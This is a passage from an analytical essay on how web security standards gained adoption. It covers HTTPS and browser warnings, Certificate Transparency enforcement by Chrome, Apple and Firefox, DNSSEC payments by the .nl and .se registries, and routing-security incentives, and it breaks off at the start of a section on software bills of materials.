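The correlation between a site's host and its use of HTTPS does not prove that the host caused the adoption. Some owners may have chosen Cloudflare because they wanted HTTPS. DigitalOcean's customers had to set up HTTPS themselves, yet slightly more of them had it than OVH's customers, who got it automatically on new sites. This is probably because people who rent a bare server tend to know how to run one, though OVH's older sites may also have lowered its figure.

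Search rankings, restricted features and browser warnings affected sites regardless of who hosted them, so they alone can't explain why Cloudflare's share was more than three times GoDaddy's. Differences in price, default settings and customers could better explain the gap. But the shared pressures may have raised adoption at every host, and hosts might not have switched HTTPS on if their customers hadn't been worried about rankings and warnings. A comparison between hosts can't measure either effect.

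Timing doesn't separate the causes either. *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues at Mozilla, reports that the share of pages loaded over HTTPS in Firefox doubled between 2016 and 2019, when all five pushes were under way. The White House had also ordered federal agencies to use HTTPS on their sites. The paper does not establish which combination caused the increase. The order of events can also mislead, since site owners who read in 2016 that warnings were coming could switch before any appeared. A large host could have learned much more by first turning on HTTPS for a randomly chosen half of its customers.

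Free certificates from Let's Encrypt can't have directly caused most of the early rise in encrypted browsing, though they became far more important later. In August 2017, about 37 per cent of the less popular sites in Mirian and colleagues' data had a valid certificate, and Let's Encrypt had issued 17 per cent of those. It therefore served about 6 per cent of all the less popular sites, some of which had previously paid for a certificate elsewhere. Its share was even smaller among leading sites, which account for most browsing.

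### From half of page loads to nearly all

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 30 and 45 per cent of pages opened in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015. The share on desktop computers passed half in 2016. About a year after the first warnings, the share had risen from 42 to 64 per cent on Android phones and from 60 to over 75 per cent on Macs. The overall share reached 95 to 99 per cent around 2020 and has barely moved since.

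HTTPS page loads rose faster than the number of secure sites because a few popular sites account for so much browsing. Felt and colleagues predicted in 2017 that less popular sites would need another five years unless a tool or hosting service produced a breakthrough. They also worried about East Asia, where the typical Firefox user then loaded 37 per cent of pages over HTTPS in Japan and 33 per cent in South Korea. By early 2025 the two countries' overall shares were 94 and 91 per cent.

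Much of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses. A home router's settings page, for instance, is often at 192.168.0.1, an address used by millions of routers. Because nobody owns that address, no authority can certify its owner. Excluding private addresses raises Chrome's HTTPS share from 84 to nearly 97 per cent on Linux computers, and from 95 to 98 per cent on Windows. Other insecure traffic comes from companies that could switch fairly easily but have never given it attention. Many of them use HTTP only for an address that immediately redirects to a secure page, so visitors never notice.

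Firefox's best-known figure, which Let's Encrypt publishes as a measure of its own progress, is much lower, at around 80 per cent worldwide. The gap seems to come mainly from the way Firefox collected the data, which undercounted HTTPS because of how it handled errors, redirects and stored pages, among other things. Kerschbaumer and colleagues added new measurements and gathered data from over 140 million users in January and early February 2025. They found that 92 per cent of page loads used HTTPS, 5.5 per cent went to local addresses over HTTP, and 2.4 per cent were other insecure loads. Without the local addresses, the HTTPS share was about 97 per cent, close to Chrome's.

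Lower HTTPS use in some regions also reduces the worldwide figure. In the new measurements, HTTPS accounted for 97 per cent of page loads in North America, 81 per cent in Africa and only about half in Sudan. Kerschbaumer and colleagues suggest that the long-running figure levelled off after 2019 because more people in poorer countries came online.

### Asking before an insecure connection

Even with near-universal adoption, browsers still face a version of Bob's problem with unsigned email. If a site seems to offer only HTTP, the browser can't tell whether the site lacks HTTPS or an attacker is blocking it. A site can prevent this by instructing browsers to always use HTTPS, but a browser receives that instruction only after a first secure visit. Browsers therefore come with a built-in list of sites that have asked to be included. The list had just over 106,000 entries in early 2025 and can't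 grow to cover billions of sites.

Google planned to deal with the remaining HTTP traffic by having Chrome ask permission before opening any public site without HTTPS. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Google made this the default for all users in October 2026. The old "Not secure" label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data, and never appeared on a quick redirect. Users can still continue to the site. Chrome asks again about a site only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks, and by default it doesn't ask about private addresses.

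Nearly 95 per cent of desktop users see none of the warnings in a given week, and fewer than 1 per cent see three or more, according to early Google figures quoted in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026). People are less likely to learn to ignore warnings they rarely see. The figures don't show whether the warnings have led more sites to switch. Some sites may have switched before October, because Google announced the date a year ahead and contacted the companies responsible for the most insecure page loads. Thompson and colleagues expected those companies to switch in time.

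### Objections

The web now depends heavily on Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for free. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) reports that at least 88 per cent of websites use encryption, and that over 60 per cent of these have certificates from Let's Encrypt. That is more than half of all websites. Aas's *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt went from serving 492 million sites to 762 million in 2025.

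If Let's Encrypt stopped working for a few hours, few people would notice, because existing certificates would remain valid. A failure that lasted for weeks would be much worse, because sites' certificates would begin to expire. The industry has agreed on shorter certificate lifetimes, which limit the damage from a wrongly issued certificate but leave less time to recover from a long outage. Because the method for requesting certificates automatically is an open standard, site owners could move to another authority that supports it. But Let's Encrypt issues ten million certificates on some days, and its competitors might struggle to take over that work at short notice.

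Because Let's Encrypt is so large, its decisions also have wide effects. In August 2025 it shut down a service that browsers used to check whether a certificate was still good, because the checks could reveal people's browsing history. At the start of that year the service was answering over four billion requests a day, and Aas admits that nobody could be sure what would happen when it closed. There was no major disruption. A slower-developing risk is losing funding, since Let's Encrypt relies on sponsors and donors who may forget about a service that works without needing attention.

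Owners of small sites complain instead that they must do extra work to avoid a warning even if they publish nothing sensitive. Certificates are free now, but some work remains. If an old address redirects through several others, each one must support HTTPS, according to Chromium's *ask before http adoption guide*. Small sites are also less well maintained. Mirian and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the less popular sites that renewed a certificate did so only after the old one had expired. Let's Encrypt has since stopped emailing reminders, so owners who haven't automated their renewals are more likely to miss one.

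Even a site with no private information can endanger its visitors. An attacker on the network can insert malicious code into any HTTP page, and one page is enough. This justifies asking owners to switch to HTTPS, but not blocking sites that never will, because millions of old sites work only over HTTP and many no longer have anyone to update them. A warning that readers can dismiss is a reasonable compromise, though readers in countries with low HTTPS use will presumably see it more often.

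The power of browser makers is the hardest objection to answer. They made HTTPS close to compulsory without a law or a vote, and they can change the terms quickly. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authority keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256. The change is part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Sites whose certificates depend on such a key have just over three months to replace them, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning. Browser makers used similar leverage to get certificate authorities to log certificates publicly.

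The main limit on this power is users' patience, since they can change browsers if too many pages stop working. Only about two million people turned on Firefox's strict mode, which warns before every insecure page, and about a third of them turned it off again. Mozilla concluded that people care about security but slightly more about browsing without interruption. A browser maker therefore has good reason to wait until most sites comply before it punishes the rest. This protects site owners from sudden demands while a standard is new, but much less once nearly everyone has adopted it.

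## How did browsers get certificate authorities to log every certificate in public?

Any certificate authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority endangers every site. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of an investigation for the Dutch government, dates the first fraudulent certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked the fraudulent certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the damage.

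DigiNotar had missed a fraudulent certificate for Google's domains. Google had no way of finding out that the certificate existed, and attackers used it for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and its users, until somebody posted it publicly on 28 August. Investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. They identified 531 fraudulent certificates but couldn't be sure there were no others, because DigiNotar kept its records on the compromised servers and the intruder had tampered with those records. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September, according to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*.

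### How the logs work

Google then developed Certificate Transparency, a system for publishing certificates in logs that anyone can read. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority prepares a "precertificate" with the same details.
2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a receipt and a promise to publish the entry. The original design usually allowed 24 hours for this.
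4. The authority embeds the timestamps in the finished certificate and gives it to the site's owner.
5. A browser that opens the site checks for enough valid timestamps from logs it recognises. If there are too few, it refuses the connection.
6. Domain owners, or companies they hire, search the logs for certificates they never requested.

The logs are append-only, meaning an operator can add entries but can't secretly change or remove them. Software computes a short fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one remains. The operator signs this final fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered an entry. Auditors can request proof that the log contains a particular certificate, or that today's version includes everything in yesterday's.

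Public logging lets a domain's owner discover a bad certificate and have it revoked, and it gives browser makers evidence for dropping an authority that misbehaves. It does not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate in the first place.

The logs offer this protection only if browsers reject unlogged certificates, because otherwise an intruder could skip the logging. But when engineers published the standard in 2013, hardly any certificates had timestamps, so a browser that required them would have blocked most secure sites. A public log for AI services would need a similar check, which would be hard to introduce for the same reason.

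Certificate authorities had little reason to start logging certificates voluntarily. They would have to pay for the new systems, and the logs would expose their mistakes to customers and browser makers. Many were probably "losers" in Ozment and Schechter's sense.

### Chrome's stages

Google began with a penalty that would not stop any site from loading. Chrome displayed the owner's legal name beside the web address of any site with an extended-validation certificate, a more expensive kind with the most thorough identity checks. In September 2013, Google announced that from the start of 2015 Chrome would stop showing the name unless the certificate met Google's logging policy.

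Stark, Sleevi and colleagues (2019) found in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that most authorities didn't begin embedding timestamps in these certificates until the month before the deadline, although they had over a year to prepare. Visitors may overlook a missing badge just as they overlook a missing "secure" icon, so the penalty probably worked because the site owners who had paid for the badge cared about it.

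Google also exempted certificates already in the logs. This initially preserved the badge on more than 70 per cent of connections that used extended-validation certificates, and the share that lost it never exceeded 4 per cent. A few authorities ignored the rule. Between the deadline and July 2018, Verizon's authority issued 8,556 extended-validation certificates, only six of them with embedded timestamps.

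The badge rule soon exposed a mistake at Symantec, a security company that owned several authorities. During an internal test on 14 September 2015, one of them created an extended-validation precertificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Google found it in the logs, and *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced the discovery four days later.

Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more using the logs and "a few minutes of work". Another audit by Symantec found 164 more certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

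This partial mandate revealed a technical problem while it still affected only one company's customers. Symantec let customers hide full domain names in the logged copy of a certificate, an option intended for private internal sites. Several large public sites had selected it by accident, and Chrome rejected the resulting timestamps. Logging failures caused 1.2 per cent of all certificate errors in Chrome during one week in September 2016, falling to 0.3 per cent by mid-October.

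Google extended the requirement to all publicly trusted certificates issued from October 2017 (Sleevi, 2016, *Announcement*). It later postponed the deadline "in order to better support other browsers" (Sleevi, 2017, *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*). In February 2018, it sent every authority in a shared industry database a timetable and a survey (O'Brien, 2018, *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*).

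The final deadline was 30 April 2018. From late July, Chrome showed a full-page warning if a site's certificate was issued after that date and didn't comply, as *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Chrome and CT Day in London* (O'Brien, 2018) had announced. Older certificates still worked, so owners didn't have to replace them, although an attacker who controlled an authority could exploit this by backdating a certificate.

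### What drove adoption

Stark and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, measured the effects using data from Chrome, which had over two billion installations. They also used Google's web crawler records from January 2018 for three lists of sites, error reports that users had agreed to share, the contents of 36 logs, and 75 threads from Chrome's help forum.

In the week ending 1 February 2018, before the general deadline, 63.2 per cent of HTTPS connections complied with Chrome's logging policy. Chrome would have penalised non-compliance on only 15 per cent of connections, so companies were logging far more certificates than they had to.

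The crawler's records help explain this. Among sites with HTTPS, 54 per cent of the 10,000 most popular complied, compared with 36 and 43 per cent on two broader lists. The table shows the share of compliant sites with each of four characteristics; a site can have more than one.

| Characteristic of the compliant site | Top 10,000 sites | 1.9 million sites visited by Chrome users | 459,000 sites in the HTTP Archive |
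|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare obtained the certificate | 42.4% | 26.6% | 42.5% |
| A Symantec authority issued it | 26.8% | 37.7% | 30.8% |
| It had extended validation | 13.4% | 15.8% | 15.9% |
| GlobalSign issued it | 10.3% | 12.3% | 9.4% |

Cloudflare logged all the certificates it served, although browsers didn't require this for most of them. As in the spread of HTTPS, one company's decision covered many sites whose owners did nothing. GlobalSign, a certificate authority, began embedding timestamps in all its certificates in autumn 2017 because it knew Chrome's general deadline was coming.

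These shares can't show what each company would have done without Chrome. Symantec might have logged some certificates anyway, and Cloudflare might have logged fewer if it hadn't expected a general requirement. The timing is more informative, because adoption grew strongly in 2015 and 2016, levelled off for much of 2017, when no new requirement took effect, and rose again as the 2018 deadline approached.

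Few connections failed after the general requirement took effect. In the week ending 2 September 2018, it applied to 42.6 per cent of connections, and 99.5 per cent of those complied. The failures still accounted for 3.4 per cent of certificate errors on main pages. Users' error reports included 9,649 sites, up from 119 in a week two months earlier. The ten sites that caused the most errors had no timestamps, and eight of them belonged to governments.

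### Why so little broke

Stark and colleagues attribute this success partly to how few organisations had to act. An authority could add timestamps for all its customers, who often didn't know the logs existed. A rival defence, public key pinning, required each site owner to tell browsers which cryptographic keys to accept. Owners found it hard to configure, few adopted it, and Google decided to remove it from Chrome.

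Enforcing the requirement in stages also helped, because it exposed problems such as Symantec's hidden names before they could affect every site. The evidence for this is weaker than that from key pinning, since no browser had tried to enforce logging all at once.

Browser makers could also decide for themselves how strictly to enforce the system. In February 2017 a log run by Venafi published two inconsistent versions of its contents after an outage at Amazon's cloud service. Google disqualified the log, but certificates with enough timestamps from other logs continued to work. Google estimated that the decision affected fewer than 2,000 certificates.

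Chrome's policy required timestamps from at least one log run by Google and one run by somebody else. This made the loss of a log less disruptive and forced an attacker to corrupt several operators to hide a certificate. But many sites relied on the same pair of logs. If Google's Pilot log and Symantec's main log had both been disqualified in February 2018, 458 of the top 10,000 sites would have needed new certificates or additional timestamps.

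### The risk of going first

A gatekeeper that enforces a new requirement before its rivals risks losing users. If a bank's website fails in Chrome but opens in Firefox, the customer may conclude that Chrome is broken. In 19 per cent of the help forum threads, users said that the affected sites worked in other browsers or that they would switch. One wrote, "I had to download another browser, which im starting to like."

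Many of these complaints came from a bug in autumn 2016 that made outdated copies of Chrome reject properly logged sites. People who post in a help forum are a small and unusual sample of users, so the threads can't show how many users Chrome lost.

Other users stayed with Chrome but ignored its warning. In the week ending 2 July 2018, users clicked through 47.8 per cent of logging errors, compared with 28.0 per cent of all certificate errors that Chrome allows users to bypass and 4.9 per cent of warnings about phishing and malicious software. Stark and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Many of the affected sites were government portals and financial services, which users may have recognised and trusted.

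During a real attack, a user who ignores the warning or switches to a browser that doesn't check timestamps will accept the fraudulent certificate. Chrome's users were therefore safer if other browsers enforced logging too.

Google could take this risk because it had so many users. Authorities had no formal obligation to log certificates, but Chrome's market share made logging "effectively required", according to Hardenize (2021). A small browser would probably have lost users without persuading many authorities to change. Stark and colleagues doubt that the system would have spread without sponsors as large as Google and Cloudflare.

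### Apple and Firefox follow

Apple enforced the requirement for certificates issued after 15 October 2018, according to *Apple Program Updates* (Spann and Basile, 2018). DigiCert (2018), a certificate authority, told its customers that Apple's rule covered all of macOS and iOS, including apps as well as the Safari browser.

Firefox waited until February 2025 to require that certificates be publicly logged. An experimental version had slowed connections, and some Firefox developers doubted that the added security was worth the investment. By 2025, enforcing the requirement was much less risky. Mozilla first ran an experiment to check that enforcement wouldn't cause problems, and Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, told site owners that anything that worked in Chrome and Safari should work in Firefox too. Firefox takes its list of trusted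 logs from Google. Enforcement reached Android phones later in 2025, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026).

Now that nearly all certificates are logged, Firefox has an alternative to online checks for revoked certificates, like those that Let's Encrypt stopped answering in 2025. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a compact list of all the revoked certificates in the logs, which Firefox downloads and consults privately. Such a list is useful only if the logs are nearly complete, so no early adopter could have had this benefit.

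### When authorities make mistakes

Each log accepts only certificates that expire between two set dates, typically six months apart, so authorities have to switch to new logs twice a year. In December 2025 sixteen authorities got this wrong and issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors the logs, describes what happened in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025).

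Chrome added two of Google's own new logs 40 days late because somebody had set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one. Two new DigiCert logs were missing from Apple's list. The sixteen authorities relied on these logs before they were ready, even though many other logs were available and both companies publish lists showing which ones to use. A week after Ayer's public warning, only five authorities had fixed their systems.

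A worse failure occurred in March 2023, when the authority Sectigo accidentally ran one of its logs for 20 hours with a test log's signing key. Twelve authorities embedded the invalid timestamps without checking the signatures, and browsers rejected over 150,000 certificates, according to SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023). Sites hosted by Cloudflare kept working because Cloudflare checks every certificate and obtains extra timestamps if it needs them.

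The site owner suffers most from such mistakes, which may be why authorities keep making them. When Ayer wrote, industry rules allowed authorities to issue unlogged certificates, even though these wouldn't work in most browsers. Authorities must publish an explanation when they break industry rules, but getting the timestamps wrong didn't break any, so they didn't have to explain it.

From 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires authorities that Chrome trusts to send each precertificate to at least one recognised log before they issue the certificate. This rule would probably not have prevented the errors of December 2025, because the authorities involved did log their precertificates, but they used logs that not every browser accepted yet or copied the timestamps incorrectly.

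The new rule also makes it harder to keep the names of internal websites private. DigiCert stopped letting customers opt out of logging on 1 June 2026. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* explains that Chrome won't accept hidden names because attackers and untrustworthy authorities could use them to conceal certificates. A company can still log a single "wildcard" certificate that covers many names, or set up a private authority that only its own devices trust.

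### Who runs the logs, and who reads them

Running a log mostly benefits other people, so the system still depends on a few organisations that are willing to pay for one. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, put the annual cloud costs of Let's Encrypt's logs at close to seven figures. *Static Certificate Transparency*, by MerkleMap, which runs a monitoring service, disputes this and calculates that storage should cost about $27,600 a year and the whole database no more than $200,000. Let's Encrypt's logs also had to serve monitors that tried to download everything, which sometimes overloaded the database.

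A newer design stores the log as ordinary files, which are much cheaper to serve. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Valsorda reports that his firm runs one for $10,000 a year and that one person working business hours could probably manage it. Let's Encrypt has switched entirely to this design and asks for sponsors and donations to support its logs.

Logs now cost less to run, but still few organizations run them. Valsorda still calls the list of operators "uncomfortably short". In spring 2026 most authorities mainly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, according to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*. Let's Encrypt appeared to be the only one that spread its certificates evenly among the available logs. Google's 2026 policy recommends, but doesn't require, that authorities contribute to the health and diversity of the logs.

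Someone also has to check the logs. Google could spot Symantec's precertificate in 2015 because it was watching the logs for its own name. The owner of a small shop is unlikely to do that without a monitoring service. SSLMate's copy of the logs takes up 51 terabytes, so few organisations can maintain their own. The newer logs are easier to download, but MerkleMap refuses to support them and may therefore miss some certificates. Almost half of the logs for certificates that expire in early 2027 use the new design.

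Browsers don't normally check that a log's operator has published a certificate as promised. They could request proof from the log, but this would reveal which site the user was visiting. Keeler concedes that the system as deployed has "relatively weak security properties", and describes a private way of auditing the logs as future work. Until browsers have one, colluding log operators could sign timestamps for a fraudulent certificate and never publish it.

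## Does paying early adopters work?

Google could make certificate authorities log their certificates because websites need Chrome's users. No one has had that kind of power over DNSSEC, the chain of signatures that protects the internet's directory of names. Some registries, the organisations that run domain endings such as .nl (the Netherlands) and .se (Sweden), paid companies to adopt DNSSEC. The registry for .com did not, which allows a comparison of adoption with and without payment.

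Without DNSSEC, an attacker can insert a false address into the directory's answers and send visitors to a fake site. As with signed email, two parties have to act to stop this. The company that runs a domain's directory entries has to sign them, and the internet provider that looks up addresses for its customers has to check the signatures. Each has little reason to start before the other, as Henneke explains in *DNSSEC for .nl* (2019).

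### Twenty cents a name

Henneke's employer, the Dutch registry SIDN, first tried to raise awareness of DNSSEC, then found that some large registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public, wanted it to stand out from competitors. Their main obstacle was the initial investment. Sweden had reported good results from paying registrars, so SIDN offered €0.20 a year for each domain name signed with DNSSEC, about 5 or 6 per cent of its fee, with deductions for signing errors. It hoped that a few big registrars would adopt it first and encourage the others to follow.

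SIDN had forecast that signed domain names would rise to about 937,000. The total reached 1.5 million, and three registrars signed more than a million of those.

*Economic incentives on DNSSEC deployment* (Le, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2018) compared domain endings with and without payments. The table shows the share of names that were signed on 31 July 2017, from *DNSSEC Operational Practices*, van Rijswijk-Deij's talk on the study. The large operators are the companies that together ran the directory entries for 80 per cent of each ending's names.

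| Ending | All names | Large operators' names | Small operators' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| .nl (paid) | 52% | 63% | 9% |
| .se (paid) | 51% | 63% | 5% |
| .com (unpaid) | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

A payment per domain name mostly goes to companies with many names. An operator has to set up its signing system and train its staff whether it has 500 names or 300,000. At 20 cents per name a year, the smaller operator would receive €100 and the larger €60,000. Fourteen operators accounted for over 80 per cent of the signed names in .nl, and three did in .se.

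### What the payments left out

Operators should replace their signing keys from time to time, because attackers have longer to crack an old key. US government guidelines recommended replacing keys of the most common length within 90 days. Only 8 per cent of large operators' signed .nl names met the guidelines on replacement, compared with 39 per cent of small operators' names. In .se the shares were 6 and 43 per cent. Most of the names that fell short kept the same key throughout the study, which followed .nl for almost 18 months. Replacing keys is complicated and risky, and the registries paid operators the same amount whether or not they did it.

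The large operators were careful about some things. In Sweden, all their signed names used a recommended signing algorithm, compared with 94 per cent of small operators' signed names. In the Netherlands, the large operators did worse than the small ones, but Le and colleagues trace this to a single company.

A signature made with an old key still stops many forgeries, but a signature protects nobody if a link in its chain is missing. One such link is a fingerprint of the domain's key, which the registry has to publish and only a registrar can submit. Many operators with a large presence in .nl and .se had also signed names under .com, .net and .org, but the fingerprint was missing for 45 to 51 per cent of those names, depending on the ending. Nobody could check those signatures, even though the operators had done nearly all the work.

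Le and colleagues suspect that these companies used one routine to sign all the domains they managed, then skipped the final step for those where it earned them nothing. *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, by Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, cites earlier work in which 31 per cent of domains with DNSSEC lacked some of the necessary records. So incomplete signing was common elsewhere too, though apparently less so than among these companies.

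### Paying for quality and for other standards

In response, SIDN now pays only for names signed with secure, modern algorithms, according to SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics*. A registrar must also use DNSSEC on at least 10 per cent of its names to qualify for any of SIDN's other payments, according to Realtime Register's *SIDN Incentives*. Slovakia's registry similarly limits one of its discounts for growth to names with DNSSEC, as SK-NIC's *The Benefit System for .sk Registrars* (2025) sets out.

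The other Dutch payments cover IPv6 and email security. *Incentivizing the adoption of (new) standards* (Wullink, 2019) lists yearly payments of 20 cents for IPv6, 16 cents for DMARC and 4 cents for STARTTLS, which encrypts mail between servers. A registrar that qualified for every payment could earn back up to 60 cents of the €3.40 fee. SIDN paid out more than €1.5 million in 2018, according to its *Registrar Scorecard yields great results*.

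In the six months after the email payments began, the number of .nl names with DMARC rose from 36,000 to 470,000. The number with STARTTLS rose from 3.2 million to 3.6 million, so registrars must have received much of the STARTTLS money for something they already did. SIDN then required DANE as well for the STARTTLS payment. DANE uses DNSSEC to confirm that a mail server's certificate is the right one. Only 453,000 names met both conditions in January 2020. That number rose to 1.26 million by January 2024, then fell to 1.05 million by January 2026.

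In 2025 SIDN began paying for security.txt, a small file that lists where to report a website's security flaws. The share of .nl websites with a valid file rose from 2.8 to 12.9 per cent within a year, according to SIDN's annual report. An automated scan can confirm that the file is valid, but not that anybody reads the security reports.

Payments may not need to be permanent. Norway's registry introduced DNSSEC at the end of 2014 and gave registrars a 10 per cent discount on names that stayed signed for a year. It ended the discount in 2017, and the share of signed names held steady, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*. SIDN's *Registrar Scorecard has a positive impact on all fronts* reports that SIDN cut its own DNSSEC payment and tightened the conditions without visible effect on growth. Once a company has automated its signing, it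 presumably saves little by stopping, but a tool with high running costs might lose its adopters as soon as the payments stopped.

### Which names, and who checks them

More than 60 per cent of .nl names are now signed with DNSSEC. But only about 1.5 million of the 6.06 million names lead to active websites, so most signed names don't have one, although some are probably used for email. A registrar paid a flat amount per name earns as much for signing an unused name as for signing a bank's. In 2018 most Dutch public bodies had signed their names, while banks had almost completely ignored DNSSEC, according to APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018). SIDN Labs recommends focusing more on how many look-ups involve both a signed name and a provider that checks the signature.

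The payments also did little to increase the checking of DNSSEC signatures. In 2018 only one in five Dutch access providers supported DNSSEC. Henneke explains that telecoms companies feared support calls from customers who ran into errors, and often outsourced the equipment involved. The two biggest companies were watching each other, and SIDN's payments were too small to interest them.

KPN, a large Dutch provider, eventually turned on checking for all its broadband and mobile customers. An engineer at SIDN estimated that this one decision covered 30 to 40 per cent of the country's internet users. A sponsor with a limited budget might therefore do better to negotiate with two or three such companies than to offer everyone a small payment.

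### What else could explain the difference

The gap between .nl and .com probably exaggerates the effect of the payments, because Dutch registrars had other help. The government put DNSSEC on a list of standards that public bodies must use or explain why they don't. PowerDNS, a widely used program for running directory servers, added support for DNSSEC, and SIDN gave registrars close technical help. Norway's registry ran free training courses and let registrars sign names without asking the owners first. Registries willing to pay for DNSSEC are also likely to promote it in other ways.

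Owners of .com domains often had trouble getting DNSSEC. Chung and colleagues bought domains from the twenty most popular registrars for .com, .net and .org. Only three offered DNSSEC for domains whose DNS records they managed, and one of those, GoDaddy, charged $35 a year. Another registrar, which took requests by web chat, accidentally attached the researchers' key fingerprint to someone else's domain.

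Small operators signed 9 per cent of their .nl names, compared with 1 per cent of their .com names, although the payments were worth little to them. Some of the difference must have other causes, such as better software or a local belief that DNSSEC is worthwhile.

There is still good evidence that the payments mattered. Large operators signed far more of their names than small ones did in .nl and .se, but not in .com. Chung and colleagues also found many registrars that supported DNSSEC properly for .nl and .se but not for other endings. Each registrar had the same staff and expertise for every ending, so a general Dutch or Swedish enthusiasm for security can't easily explain the difference. The registries' audits might explain it, but registrars cared about the audits partly because money depended on them.

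Neighbouring countries differed just as sharply. In 2018, 58 per cent of Norway's names were signed, compared with 54 per cent of Sweden's, 2 per cent of Denmark's and 1 per cent of Finland's. But ten registrars accounted for 98.4 per cent of Norway's signed names, so a national figure may reflect the decisions of a few companies, which might have had their own reasons to sign. Denmark's registry now pays registrars DKK 2 a year for each signed name, according to Punktum dk's *Incentive agreement*. Comparing Danish registrars before and after the payments began would be fairer than comparing .nl with .com.

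### A lasting advantage for going first

SIDN's offer gave registrars little reason to hurry, because one that waited a year lost only that year's payments. Bitcoin, the digital currency, gave early adopters an advantage over late ones. Its software gives new coins to people who help run the network, and these were much easier to earn at the start. The coins would become valuable only if many more people joined, so early adopters also had a reason to recruit others. Thaler cites Bitcoin as an example of how a long-term advantage can persuade people to adopt something whose initial costs exceed its initial benefits.

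Thaler doesn't estimate how much of Bitcoin's growth came from this advantage. The advantage appeals mainly to people who already expect the system to succeed, since a share in a failed standard is worth nothing. Latecomers may object to a system that permanently favours those who joined first, and people who join for the money may not care whether it works as intended. A security standard could offer its first members a smaller reward, such as permanently lower fees, but the reward would have to make up for the risk of going first.

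### Paying a few well-placed networks

Another approach is to pay only a few adopters and rely on competition to bring in the rest. Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, simulated this for internet routing. Networks use a protocol called BGP to announce which addresses they can reach, but BGP can't confirm that these announcements are true. Secure versions can, but a network can verify a route only if every network along it has adopted one.

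Under the proposal, networks with the secure version would use it as a tie-breaker between equally good routes. Suppose two internet providers can both carry traffic from Sprint, a large American carrier, to the same customer. If Sprint and one of the providers adopt the secure version, Sprint will send its traffic through that provider. The other provider will lose income, which gives it a reason to adopt too. About 85 per cent of networks have no customers of their own, so their providers would set them up with a simplified version.

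In the simulation, a provider adopts if u′ > (1 + θ)u, where u is the customer traffic it carries now, u′ is the traffic it expects to carry after adopting, and θ (theta) is the cost of adoption as a share of its profit from current traffic. The simulation used a map of about 36,000 networks and started with ten early adopters: five large carriers and five companies that send out a lot of content, including Google and Facebook. With θ at 5 per cent, 85 per cent of all networks ended up adopting, and 65 per cent of routes became secure.

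At that cost, almost any group of early adopters was enough. At 10 per cent or more, the choice mattered, and the five best-connected carriers led to much more adoption than 200 networks picked at random. At 50 per cent, even starting with the 200 best-connected carriers brought adoption to only 53 per cent of networks. Almost all of those were customers that their providers had upgraded, so competition accounted for very little of the adoption.

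The early adopters' advantage didn't last in the simulation. One provider's traffic rose to 125 per cent of its original level, then fell back as its competitors caught up. Providers that still hadn't adopted at the end had lost 13 per cent of their traffic on average, although some had no competitors for their customers and so were under no pressure to adopt. A few adopters could gain by switching security off, because it had moved traffic onto connections that earned them nothing.

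Gill and colleagues say that their model can't predict what would happen in practice. *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, a 2011 critique sent to a mailing list for network operators, called the model's account of providers' finances misleadingly naive. Gill and colleagues replied that other pressures, such as regulation, could only help. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because if providers don't earn money the way the model assumes, losing traffic may not push them to adopt.

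SIDN also hoped that a few large companies would draw in the rest, but by 2017 small Dutch operators had signed only 9 per cent of their domain names. Customers rarely notice whether a domain has DNSSEC, so small operators that ignored it were unlikely to lose business to larger ones that had adopted it. In the routing proposal, by contrast, each new adopter can take paying traffic from its competitors.

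## Have government rules made software bills of materials useful?

Laws and purchasing rules have pushed many companies to produce software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are machine-readable lists of the components in a piece of software, but few customers receive them and even fewer use them. Similarly, SIDN's payments got Dutch companies to sign millions of domain names but did much less to get anyone to check the signatures.

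### Searching for a flaw

Most programs contain libraries, which are packages of code written by other developers, and many libraries contain other libraries. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each component's name, version and maker, and shows which components depend on which.

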